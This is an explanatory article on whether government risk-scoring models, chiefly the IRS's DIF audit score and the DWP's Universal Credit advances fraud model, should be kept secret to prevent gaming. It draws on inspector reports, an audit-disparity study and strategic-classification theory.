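# Should scoring models used on people who may game them be secret or public?

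## What these models score and what there is to disclose

Tax authorities and benefit offices receive far more returns and claims than they can check, so many use a scoring model, a formula or trained program that turns facts about a person or case into a number. Staff use the number to rank or select cases. The agencies usually keep the details secret, mainly to prevent gaming, which means changing a fact used in the score to get a better result without changing what the agency wants to measure. Critics answer that secrecy also hides errors and bias from the people who could point them out. Much of this dispute depends on which facts go into a score and who supplies them.

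### One tax return and one benefit claim

A plumber in the United States might spend half the year on an employer's payroll and half working for herself. Her federal tax return lists her wages, which her employer also reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and her business revenue and expenses, most of which nobody else reports. An IRS program assigns weights to certain features of the return and adds them up to get her Discriminant Function (DIF) score. A high score means that an audit would probably change the tax she owes, based on past audits of similar returns.

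A high score leads to an audit only if an experienced examiner, called the classifier, selects the return. Under the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), staff take returns in descending order of score within each type and year. The classifier reads the whole return alongside third-party income reports, earlier years' figures and sometimes property or vehicle records. A questionable $6,000 expense matters if total expenses are $30,000 but ordinarily does not if they are $300,000, while airplane costs in a plumber's accounts stand out even if they are small. The classifier then accepts the return as filed or selects it for audit, typically on no more than three issues, and a different employee carries out the audit. The IRS also wants an automated tool to replace the human classifier "when appropriate". Selection is not a finding of guilt, and some audits end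 in a refund, according to an older IRS fact sheet, *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006).

A new claimant of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if he cannot cover his rent until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) immediately runs his claim data through a machine-learning model, which it describes in a public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, estimates the probability that this one is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, requests above a cut-off (a threshold where treatment changes) go to staff for review. The employee who reviews a request sees no score and does not know whether the model flagged it, because the DWP mixes in a control group of requests chosen at random. The employee then pays or declines the advance.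 For requests that the model flags and staff approve, the median delay is one day.

The DWP can also use the control group to test the model. In 2024–25 the model was about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection. That ratio doesn't show how many honest people it flags. If one request in a hundred were fraudulent, a model three times better than chance would still be wrong about 97 of every hundred people it picked. The direct yield has been small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports about 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million saved over three years, whereas the DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

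The IRS works down a list of returns ranked by score, so the score a cheat has to stay below to avoid a check depends on staffing and on everyone else's returns. In a system with a threshold, that score changes only when the agency moves the threshold.

### Three kinds of model

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). Suppose 5 in 100 ordinary tax returns are wrong, so the odds of an error are 5 to 95. If unusually high expenses double those odds to 10 to 95, the probability of an error becomes about 9.5 per cent. The factor of two is the odds ratio for high expenses. Anyone who has the list of weights can do this calculation by hand.

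A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether expenses exceed half of takings and, if so, whether the business reports a loss. Software builds the tree from past cases, choosing at each step the question that best separates the good cases from the bad. A new case gets its score from the past cases with the same answers. Changing an amount by a dollar usually makes no difference, but at a branching point it can send the case down another path.

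Tree ensembles add up or average the results of many trees. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) explains the two main methods. In bagging, the software grows hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of past cases, and combines their votes; a random forest also restricts the trees to randomly chosen inputs. In boosting, the software grows trees one after another, giving extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Combining trees improves accuracy but makes the model hard to read, because no single tree accounts for the result. An ordinary reader would therefore learn very little from a published ensemble, though someone with the file and a computer could enter different answers and see how the score changes.

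### Who the models score

A scored population is adversarial if some of its members gain from a wrong score and can alter some of the inputs. It includes deliberate evaders, people who make mistakes, and honest people in unusual circumstances, so calling it adversarial does not accuse any particular member.

Mistakes are common where the rules are hard and no employer withholds the tax. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the unpaid tax from sole proprietors' underreported income at about $80 billion a year. Experts GAO surveyed for *Sole Proprietor Compliance* (2023) thought these taxpayers may find the guidance too technical. GAO estimated that at least 61 per cent of sole proprietors understated their net business income on their 2001 returns, but that a small proportion of them accounted for most of the missing tax. These estimates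 don't separate deliberate underreporting from mistakes.

A model may also wrongly flag honest people with unusual lives, because it scores them only by their resemblance to past cases. If the plumber's van burns out in March, her expenses for the year may look padded. In its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP found that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud less often in the referrals from those groups. The department said it would retrain the model.

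All these people might respond if they learned the rule, but much of what they did would not be gaming. Gaming, unlike compliance, leaves the tax or benefit wrong in the person's favour. A taxpayer who declares a job she had meant to leave out, because she hears that the IRS compares wages with employers' reports, is complying, whatever her motive. De Laat's examples of evasion include a tax cheat who stops giving to charity because large donations are a red flag. If an honest donor did the same, she would lose a deduction and the Treasury would lose nothing.

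### What an agency can disclose, and to whom

"Publish the algorithm" can mean several things. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing, using the DWP's practice for advances as the example.

| Item | What a person could do with it | Advances model |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Ask about it | Public |
| Its purpose | Dispute whether the agency is predicting the right thing | Public: the probability of fraud |
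| Error rates | Judge whether checks fall on the right people | Partly public: results against random selection, and comparisons between some groups |
| Input variables | Learn which facts count, but not how much | Secret, beyond "claim characteristics" |
| Weights, or the structure of the trees | Work out which change lowers the score most | Secret |
| The cut-off | Learn how large a change is enough | No figure in the DWP's record |
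| The person's own score | See how close a check is and, with repeated tries, infer the rest | Hidden even from the reviewing employee |

The bottom of this order is debatable. A single score reveals little about the formula, but IRS lawyers treat it as part of the secret. In an internal email released as the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), counsel reasoned that a statute protecting the standards for selecting returns also covers a DIF score, and said the agency would withhold it.

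The DWP also withholds information that would not obviously help someone cheat. It cites section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law enforcement exemption, to withhold the model's name, its version and the scale of its use. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the scale at around one million people a year. It is hard to see how knowing that number would help a claimant decide what to change on a form.

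Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. An agency can show the same weights to the public, the person concerned, a court hearing that person's case, an inspector with legal powers, or a researcher under a confidentiality agreement. Operational transparency means giving the working criteria to the people the model scores. Audit transparency means giving the model to an inspector, court or similar body without publishing it. De Laat starts with full publication as the default but concludes that only oversight bodies should have full access, and that each affected person should get an explanation of the decision about them. He accepts that these explanations might give someone clues for next time, but only to a very limited extent. Other schemes release some parts of a model and hold back the rest.

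### Three questions about an input

To judge whether a disclosure would let people game a model, Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, begin with proxies. A proxy is an observable fact that stands in for something the agency wants to know and cannot see, such as whether a return understates the tax. The two legal scholars then ask:

1. How closely is the proxy tied to what ought to decide the case?
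2. How easily can the person alter it?
3. If the person does alter it, does a mistaken decision follow?

Disclosure does damage only when the answers to all three questions are unfavourable. For nationality, the second answer is favourable, as Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, points out about a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications. Applicants who learned that the tool used nationality could not have changed theirs, but they could have argued against its use.

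The wage figure on the plumber's tax return is closely tied to what she earned, because her employer counted the money and sent the IRS its own figure. She can enter a lower number, but the mismatch alone may trigger an audit, and she could change the employer's figure only with the employer's help or by earning less. If she responds to the rule by reporting her wages in full, that doesn't lead to a mistaken decision. Official estimates support this. Barry Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans report wages with 99 per cent accuracy, whereas the net misreporting rate is about 55 per cent for income that third parties report little or not at all.

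The answers to the first two questions are the opposite for her expenses. High expenses may mean padding or a bad year, so they are only loosely tied to understated tax. She can also change the figure in seconds. The manipulation cost of an input is the money, effort, lost benefit or risk of penalty involved in changing it. Here it is mostly the chance that an auditor asks for receipts.

Firms can readily change the business costs they declare, as a natural experiment in Ecuador shows. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines firms that the tax authority had notified of gaps between their declared revenue and third-party records. Most firms did not respond. Those that did raised their declared revenue, matching the third-party figure where the authority had supplied one. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the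 state collected little more tax. The authority had disclosed a discrepancy and no scoring formula, so the study does not directly test the effect of publishing a score. It does show that firms corrected the revenue figure, which the authority could verify, and offset the increase with costs that it could not verify.

The third question is hard to answer for expenses. Suppose the plumber's true costs are $10,000, she has been claiming $30,000, and she learns that claims above $20,000 are checked. If she cuts her claim to $19,500, the Treasury gains tax on another $10,500, but she keeps a false deduction of $9,500 that nobody will now examine. A neighbour with the same true costs, who used to claim them honestly for fear of an audit, may also start claiming $19,500. Whether publication loses the Treasury money depends on how many taxpayers resemble the plumber and how many resemble the neighbour,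 which reasoning alone cannot settle.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about gaming are "over-blown". They add that a model with many inputs may contain several that are easy to change, but a person will probably have to change a number of inputs together to alter the result, and cannot tell which ones without knowing the weights. They also suspect some agencies of using the threat of gaming to hide weak proxies or avoid scrutiny.

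The agencies have mostly replied in general terms. When an inspector urged the Home Office in 2020 to publish as much as possible about the visa tool, it answered, in Sinclair's account, that this would help "unscrupulous parties to actively manipulate the immigration system". The agencies could reply more precisely that a few manipulable inputs may be enough to game a score. Where a model adds up weights, a taxpayer six points above the cut-off can get below it by changing one entry worth seven points, even if she can't change any others. Taxpayers don't all need to understand the formula either, because one paid preparer who does can apply it to every client's return.

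Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that an automated rule, unlike a human official, won't detect when everyone starts giving the same convenient answer. They also consider false reporting a minor danger because decision makers can rely on verified or third-party data. The IRS can do that for the plumber's wages, but it has only her word for most of her expenses until it opens an audit.

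## The secret score the US tax agency uses to pick audits

The IRS has ranked tax returns by their DIF scores since 1971 and still treats the variables and weights as secret. But outsiders know a good deal about the score, because an IRS employee has described how the agency built it and federal inspectors have compared the audits it leads to with audits that start in other ways.

### How the IRS built the formula

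In 1960, IRS staff still picked individual returns for audit by hand and could not review them all. The agency then programmed its examiners' rules of thumb into a computer, which flagged far more returns than the agency could audit. Ranking returns by the number of rules they broke helped, but it gave every rule the same weight and counted overlapping rules as separate evidence. John Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* explains how the agency moved from counting broken rules to using a formula.

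The IRS built DIF from audits it was already doing. Every three years, examiners in its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program audited a probability sample of individual returns in depth. Ordinary audits cover only returns that someone already suspects, but these also revealed errors in returns that looked fine. Statisticians divided the sample into classes by income and type of business and fitted a separate formula to each, so DIF is a family of formulas.

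Within each class, they compared returns where the audit had raised the tax a lot with returns where it had changed the tax little or not at all. They left out moderate increases, which looked like a mixture of the two, and decreases, which had no distinctive profile. Administrators later found it politically unacceptable to leave out decreases, so the formulas now look for large changes in either direction. Hiniker expected this to make the formulas somewhat less accurate.

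The method, discriminant analysis, goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in the 1930s. It finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates two groups. Take an invented class of small businesses. Expenses average 80 per cent of takings on the returns that needed an audit and 60 per cent on the others, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 in both groups. Charitable gifts average 6 per cent of income in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, with a standard deviation of 4. If expenses and gifts are unrelated within each group, each weight is the difference between the averages divided by the square of the standard deviation:

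- Expenses: (80 − 60) / 20² = 0.05
- Gifts: (6 − 4) / 4² = 0.125

A return with expenses of 90 per cent and gifts of 2 per cent scores 90 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.125 = 4.75. One with expenses of 70 per cent and gifts of 12 per cent scores 5.0, so it ranks higher despite its lower expenses.

The method also corrects for overlap between measurements. Suppose vehicle costs average 7.5 per cent of takings on the bad returns and 6 per cent on the good ones, with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with total expenses. Used alone, vehicle costs would get a weight of 1.5 / 3², or about 0.17. Once total expenses are in the formula, the weight on vehicle costs is exactly zero, because their correlation with total expenses explains the whole difference. A taxpayer who guessed that vehicle costs affected the score would be wrong, even though they are higher on bad returns.

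Real tax entries are too skewed for raw dollar amounts to work well, so the IRS split the range of each entry into about ten zones. For each zone, it divided the share of returns needing an audit that fell in the zone by the share of other returns that did. In Hiniker's made-up example, 20 per cent of returns needing an audit and 8 per cent of the rest report between $201 and $225 for some item, a ratio of 2.5. With a weight of 2, an entry in that zone adds 5 points to the score, while an entry of $226 adds only 2. If the real tables have similar jumps, anyone who had them could sometimes take several points off their score by changing an entry by a dollar.

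The statisticians then removed the least useful entries one by one until removing another would have made the formula worse, which usually left 10 to 15 entries. They also refitted each formula using only the higher-scoring returns, roughly the top half of the sample, because the agency only cared about how returns ranked near the top. That improved the ranking there by 10 to 15 per cent.

The final test used 13,000 returns that nobody had reviewed. DIF, the two older computer methods and human reviewers each selected returns to audit, and examiners audited all the selected returns. DIF was the best at finding large tax changes, though Hiniker doesn't say by how much.

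### How Congress protected it

In the 1970s Susan and Philip Long, a married couple, sued the IRS under the Freedom of Information Act for data from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the random audits behind DIF. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that the computer tapes were agency records, and that the IRS could not refuse to release them merely because it would first have to delete names and other identifiers. The ruling threatened the secrecy of DIF, because a statistician with the audit results could have fitted a similar formula.

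Congress responded in 1981 by adding a sentence to section 6103(b)(2) of the *Internal Revenue Code*. Under this sentence, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or "data used or to be used for determining such standards", if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of the tax laws. This covers the data the Longs had asked for. The Secretary does not have to estimate the harm.

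IRS lawyers relied on this statute in their 2019 email about individual scores. They were answering a question about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence, and added that the agency did not also need to claim any special privilege. They quoted the sentence only as far as the word "examination", leaving out the condition about serious impairment.

Taxpayers can usually get a copy of the examiner's file on them, but the IRS's *Disclosure of Official Information* (2025) requires employees to withhold the DIF score, even if it is a zero or a blank space.

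### What inspectors found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog inside the Treasury, can see the scores. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level Could* (2019) compared the scores of returns filed in 2015 with the results of their audits. It split each of 11 classes of return into four bands by score, and in seven classes the top band did not bring in the most tax per audit. The IRS objected to the short period, the choice of bands and the omission of some examiners. TIGTA then repeated the comparison with 20 bands and about 41,000 audits, and the top band did not bring in the most tax per audit in nine classes. When TIGTA capped extreme results, the number was seven.

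A score could rank returns quite well and still fail this test because its best results were in the nineteenth band out of twenty. In the largest class, with 9,771 audits, the average assessment rose from $3,921 in the bottom band to $10,542 in the eighteenth. In another class it fell from $3,610 to $2,131 over the same range. IRS researchers pointed out that the audited returns came from the top 2 or 3 per cent of scores, where differences are harder to detect. DIF is meant to predict whether a significant change is likely, not how large it will be. Classifiers had already removed some high-scoring returns, and the agency kept no record of this by score, so nobody can separate their effect on the results from the formula's. TIGTA's evidence shows that the order near the top is unreliable in many classes, but it doesn't show that DIF is no better than chance.

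A second inspection, TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income Pose Significant Compliance* (2020), compared DIF with the agency's other reasons for choosing a return. It looked at sole proprietors who reported no business receipts but claimed losses. The table shows their audits alongside those from some of the IRS's main selection programs for 2014 to 2018.

| Audited returns | Average assessment |
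|---|---|
| No receipts, business loss of $100,000 or more (1,142 returns) | $53,183 |
| Offshore accounts and international issues | $17,635 |
| DIF | $15,185 |
| No receipts, business loss under $100,000 (28,236 returns) | $9,422 |
| Random research sample | $5,952 |

TIGTA recommended a national trial of the $100,000 rule and had found another 33,176 returns that met it but that the IRS had not selected for audit. The IRS refused, saying its existing methods already covered these businesses well. The comparison probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the IRS had already chosen to audit the 1,142 returns, and the unaudited ones may be less suspicious. A rule that requires a large loss will also tend to produce large assessments. Still, a gap of $38,000 per audit seems big enough to justify the trial.

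Three earlier regional projects, also aimed at sole proprietors, found 11 to 55 per cent more tax per hour than DIF audits, but slightly less per return in two of the three regions.

In 2020 the inspectors found that the latest document describing how the IRS develops DIF dated from May 2014, and the one before that from January 2005. The agency had last compared DIF with other statistical techniques about 13 years earlier, although it had approved money for a new comparison in 2019. The IRS had told TIGTA in 2019 that it had since updated the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes in the first inspection, so the formulas may be newer than the documentation. But only a few employees may see the development details, and TIGTA worried that their knowledge would be lost as staff changed.

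### Race and the choice of what to predict

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough outside study of IRS audit selection, though it is mostly about a program other than DIF. It covers about 148 million returns for 2014, some 780,000 audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random research audits from 2010 to 2014. On his first day in office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their work affects racial equity. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence, Treasury economists then gave a Stanford team access to anonymised tax data. The team first released its results in January 2023. The IRS also explained its selection processes to members of the team, but IRS rules barred them from publishing anything that would help taxpayers manipulate their chances of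 an audit.

The IRS does not record race, so the team estimated the probability that each filer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked these estimates against about 2.5 million North Carolina filers whose race appeared in voter records. Then they measured the gap in audit rates in two ways:

1. They averaged audit rates across all filers, weighting each filer by the probability of being Black, and did the same for the probability of not being Black. This understates the gap, because each average includes people from the other group.
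2. They fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, and took the difference between its two ends. This overstates the gap, because the IRS audited people with a higher estimated probability more often even when their actual race was the same.

The North Carolina data supported both claims about direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Across that range, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

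Most of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among everyone else, the gap was below 0.2 percentage points. Across all taxpayers, the gap in office and field audits, where DIF matters most, was below 0.02 percentage points.

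About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came through the Dependent Database, a program that checks claims about children against records such as birth certificates and custody orders. According to FedScoop, a machine-learning model then gives each flagged return a risk score. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by post, and no human classifier reviews the returns selected by the Dependent Database first.

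To find out why the gap arose, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits, where the true errors were known, to simulate other ways of choosing claimants to audit. They trained some random forests to predict how much credit a person had wrongly claimed, and others to predict the total tax the person had underreported from any source. They also simulated perfect selection, as if the IRS knew the true amounts in advance. The table gives the lower of their two estimates of the share of claimants audited. In every row the IRS audits about 1.45 per cent of all claimants.

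| Basis for choosing claimants | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reverses the gap. A search for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child, an error that was more common among Black claimants. If the model searches for total underreporting instead, it mostly finds people who hid business income, and the largest cases disproportionately involved non-Black claimants. The IRS's actual choices look much like the predictions of overclaimed credits, which fits the government's publicly stated purpose for the Dependent Database.

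The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the agency had known exactly who overclaimed credits and chosen audits on that basis, the gap would have been smaller, so prediction errors probably add to it. One possible source of error is that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

Changing the target would also shift audits toward EITC returns with substantial business income. Auditing one of these costs the IRS about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns, so the agency would probably do fewer audits. But the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

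Elzayn and colleagues published the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Keeping selection confidential made the disparity harder to measure, because outsiders needed special access to tax records. But the model's most important feature, its target, was already public, and an agency can disclose and debate a target without revealing any weights.

The agency accepted the main finding fairly quickly. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that initial internal research supported it. In September the IRS (2023) reported that its own work had validated the general findings. It promised to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially, and it had already adjusted how the risk score uses information about where children live. It was also testing two other ways to choose EITC cases.

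*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the government auditor GAO, then found further problems in the same system. Some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. GAO also criticised how the IRS measures success. If a taxpayer does not answer the letter, the agency cancels the credit and records a successful audit, although it has not confirmed any error. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could select people who are unlikely to answer. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

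The promised shift may not have lasted. A later letter to acting commissioner Scott Bessent, released by the Senate Finance Committee, put the audit rate at 0.7 per cent for EITC claimants and 0.6 per cent for people earning between $500,000 and $1 million. Its signatories feared that staff and budget decisions were moving audits back towards low- and middle-income people.

### The newer models

DIF audits were already declining before the current wave of machine learning, but so were field audits in general. DIF accounted for 119,842 of the 254,389 field audits of individuals that the IRS closed in 2014 and 64,328 of the 132,513 it closed in 2018, a little under half in both years.

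The IRS has since built models that may take over parts of the process. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a model that classifies individual returns, which human classifiers used to do. The IRS told the inspectors that the model had freed 14 classifiers to carry out audits, which might bring in another $26.1 million a year. The agency's manual still describes human review, so the model probably hasn't fully replaced the classifiers. A companion model for selecting individual returns was in a pilot phase, and two others look for unusual entries on corporate returns and for risky large partnerships.

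Unlike DIF, these models are unsupervised, meaning the IRS trains them on current returns without labelling which past returns turned out to be wrong. The classification model learns how the lines of a return normally relate to each other, and the IRS uses it to find returns that may not comply. Normal patterns depend on everyone else's returns that year, so a leaked copy of the model might go out of date faster than a leaked DIF formula. But people can guess without seeing any model that the basic strategy is to make a return look ordinary, and a tax preparer with thousands of clients already has a fair idea of what an ordinary return looks like.

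TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its new models choose better audits than the methods they replaced. It also recommended using past audit results to improve the models, and trying tree ensembles and other combinations of models. The IRS agreed to set up monitoring if it had the staff, and said it already used ensembles where appropriate.

The IRS is also changing the random audits it still uses to fit the DIF formulas. In 2024 GAO reported that the agency was piloting AI to choose the research sample but had not finished documenting the models. GAO also described an IRS adjustment for errors that examiners miss, which raises the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. If that adjustment is roughly right, the audits used to fit DIF find only about half of the underreported tax.

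The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development, according to Nexairi's *What is the IRS using AI for in 2026?* (2026), which summarises a GAO report from March 2026. Money reports that the agency also paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for case selection, though it is unclear whether the IRS will take the work further.

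### What secrecy is worth

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much less effective DIF would be if the IRS released it. TIGTA lists nine internal studies of DIF and its alternatives from 1981 to 2006. They compare DIF with decision trees, neural networks and outside contractors' methods, or record its history. As TIGTA describes them, none tested the effect of publishing the formula. The original trial on 13,000 returns doesn't measure this either, because the people who filed those returns could not have known the formula. Laboratory experiments have tested rules that resemble DIF, but not DIF itself.

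DIF audits brought in an average of $15,185 each, and research audits $5,952. If publishing DIF made it no better than the research sample, each audit would bring in about $9,200 less. At the 2018 volume of 64,328 audits, the loss would be roughly $590 million a year.

The figure is only a rough ceiling. Some of DIF's advantage comes from the classifiers, who would still screen returns after publication. The research sample is not a simple random sample, and its audits cover nearly the whole return. Publication could also make the score worse than chance if the worst offenders adapted fastest.

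Effects on people the IRS never audits could matter more. TIGTA cites a 1996 IRS study which estimated that audits deter more than 11 times as much underpayment as they directly uncover. If people pay what they owe partly because they don't know what triggers an audit, publishing the formula could cost the Treasury far more than $590 million. If publication instead led people to correct the entries the formula uses, the Treasury might gain. The 1996 study cannot show which effect would be larger, because it used statewide data on audits from 1982 to 1991, when the formula was secret.

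The IRS could test on a small scale whether publishing a formula makes it worse at separating good returns from bad ones. It fits a separate formula to each class of return and already carries out random audits. It could publish the formula for one class, keep the rest secret, and use the next round of random audits to see whether the published formula had become less accurate.

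## Mathematical models of hiding or publishing the rule

No agency appears to have run a test like that, so the argument about publication relies heavily on mathematical models. Most come from strategic classification, the study of prediction rules whose subjects change their inputs in response. The models reach opposite conclusions about secrecy, mainly because they make different assumptions about who can change an input, what people believe about a hidden rule, and how well the agency can predict people's responses.

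### The basic game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the standard version as a game with two steps. First an agency publishes a rule. Then each person decides whether to change their inputs, comparing the gain from a better decision with the manipulation cost. In symbols:

- *x* stands for a person's true inputs, and *h*(*x*) for the decision the person deserves, +1 for approval or −1 for refusal.
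- *f* is the agency's rule, which also gives +1 or −1.
- *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing the inputs from *x* to *y*.
- Δ(*x*) is what the person reports in the end, which is whichever *y* makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) largest.

Going from refusal to approval is worth 2 to a person, so they change their inputs only if doing so costs less than 2. The agency wants its decision on the reported inputs, *f*(Δ(*x*)), to equal *h*(*x*) as often as possible. High scores are good for the person here, unlike high DIF scores. For tax audits, "approval" means not auditing a return.

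Suppose true scores run evenly from 0 to 100, people at 50 or above deserve approval, approval is worth 2, and each extra point costs 0.2. People will then pay for up to 10 extra points. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 50, undeserving people with 40 to 50 points raise their scores to 50, and 10 per cent of decisions are wrong. If it publishes a cut-off of 60, deserving people with 50 to 60 points raise their scores to 60, and nobody below 50 finds it worthwhile to do the same. Every decision is then right, but deserving people with 50 to 60 points have to pay to be approved.

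Now suppose the agency keeps the cut-off of 60 but hides it. The errors depend on what people believe:

| Beliefs about the hidden cut-off of 60 | Deserving people refused | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Half know it, half think it is 55 | Scores of 50 to 60 in the mistaken half | 5% |
| Half know it, half think it is 65 | Scores of 50 to 55 in the mistaken half | 2.5% |
| Nobody has any idea, so nobody changes anything | All scores of 50 to 60 | 10% |

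In the first row, mistaken people with 50 to 55 points raise their scores to 55 and stop, while those with 55 to 60 think they have already passed. In the second, people below 55 think approval is out of reach. The agency could remove the error in the last row by lowering the hidden cut-off to 50, but it would have to know that nobody would respond.

### Rules that allow for gaming

The published cut-off of 60 works because the agency raised it by exactly as much as people can gain. Hardt and colleagues proved a general version of this for separable costs, *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest case, each set of inputs has its own cost, and moving to a set with a higher cost costs the difference. Their example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict how well a child will do. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid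 of books is free.

With separable costs, the best published rule is always to approve anyone whose reported inputs would have cost at least a certain amount. To set this cut-off, the agency takes a sample of cases with known right answers, finds the cost that best separates the good from the bad, and adds about 2 units.

Given enough cases, this method gets as close as the agency likes to the best accuracy that any published rule could achieve, but the guarantee requires a very large number of cases. With the nearly 72,000 random audits that Elzayn and colleagues used, the formula guarantees, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the method comes within about 22 percentage points of the best. Worst-case guarantees of this kind are usually far too pessimistic, so the method might do much better in practice. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues showed that even getting very close to the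 best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method works quickly on every large problem.

Allowing for gaming when training a model can make a large difference to its accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats an earlier spam experiment with simulated gaming. An ordinary model was 81 per cent accurate without gaming and about 54 per cent accurate with it, on data where guessing is 50 per cent accurate. On further data sets, a model trained with the correct manipulation costs was nearly as accurate under gaming as an ordinary model was without it. Researchers have similarly trained tree ensembles to withstand altered inputs.

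The difficulty for a tax agency is getting the costs right. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because they require that, between any two sets of inputs, a move in at least one direction is free. That doesn't fit the plumber's expenses, because she pays more tax if she lowers her claim to avoid an audit and risks a penalty if she raises it.

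A second problem is that most of these models treat the manipulation cost as fixed, but publishing a cut-off lowers that cost for some lies by making them safer, as with the plumber's neighbour. If the agency chose the cut-off using the old costs, the cut-off would be too lenient.

### When only the undeserving respond

In the first example, deserving people can raise their scores as easily as anyone else, but an honest taxpayer often can't, because the only ways to do so may be to make a false entry or give up a deduction.

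Suppose the scores are the same, but only undeserving people change their inputs, and they can gain up to 30 points. With a published cut-off of 50, everyone with a score of 20 to 50 gets through, and 30 per cent of decisions are wrong. Raising the cut-off doesn't help. At 65, the agency wrongly approves 15 per cent of people and wrongly refuses another 15 per cent, and the total is 30 per cent for every cut-off from 50 to 80. A hidden cut-off of 50 produces no errors if nobody guesses it. If a tenth of the people within reach learn the cut-off from a tax preparer, 3 per cent of decisions are wrong, and if everyone within reach learns it, the figure returns to 30 per cent.

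*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains that, in general, an agency can sort everyone correctly even when they all know the rule, if people who deserve a better result can always raise their scores more easily than people who don't. Gaming makes scores less informative when people's ability to game varies for reasons unrelated to merit.

Tax audits and benefit checks are probably closer to the second example because of the threat of punishment. Honest people won't risk a false statement to avoid a check they would pass anyway, whereas someone who has already hidden income may have little to lose from changing another line. The figure of 30 points is invented, however, and nobody knows the real one. An agency that ranks cases, as the IRS does, also has some protection that a fixed cut-off lacks, because the order stays the same if everyone gains 10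 points. The ranking gets worse only when some people gain more than others.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied people who cannot see the rule *f* and work out an estimate *f̂* from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as the error when people respond to the estimate minus the error when they respond to the real rule:

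price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

In the first row of the table above, hiding the cut-off raises the error by 5 points, from zero to 5 per cent. In the example where only the undeserving respond, hiding it lowers the error by 30 points.

Their main theorem gives a condition that guarantees a positive price. Let *E* be everyone whose decision changes when the agency hides the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that every one of these people would pass under the published rule and fail under the hidden one. Some deserve to pass, so refusing them is a new error. The others don't, so refusing them corrects an error that the published rule would have made. The number of corrections can't be larger than the number of errors under publication. So if *E* is more than twice as large as the published rule's error, the new errors must outnumber the corrections:

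P(*E*) > 2 err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁

Here *f*\* is the best possible published rule, and ε₁ is the extra error that arises because the agency learned its rule from limited data. In the first example, *E* is 5 per cent of people and the published error is zero, so the condition holds. In the second, the condition does not hold, because *E* is 30 per cent and would have to exceed 60 per cent.

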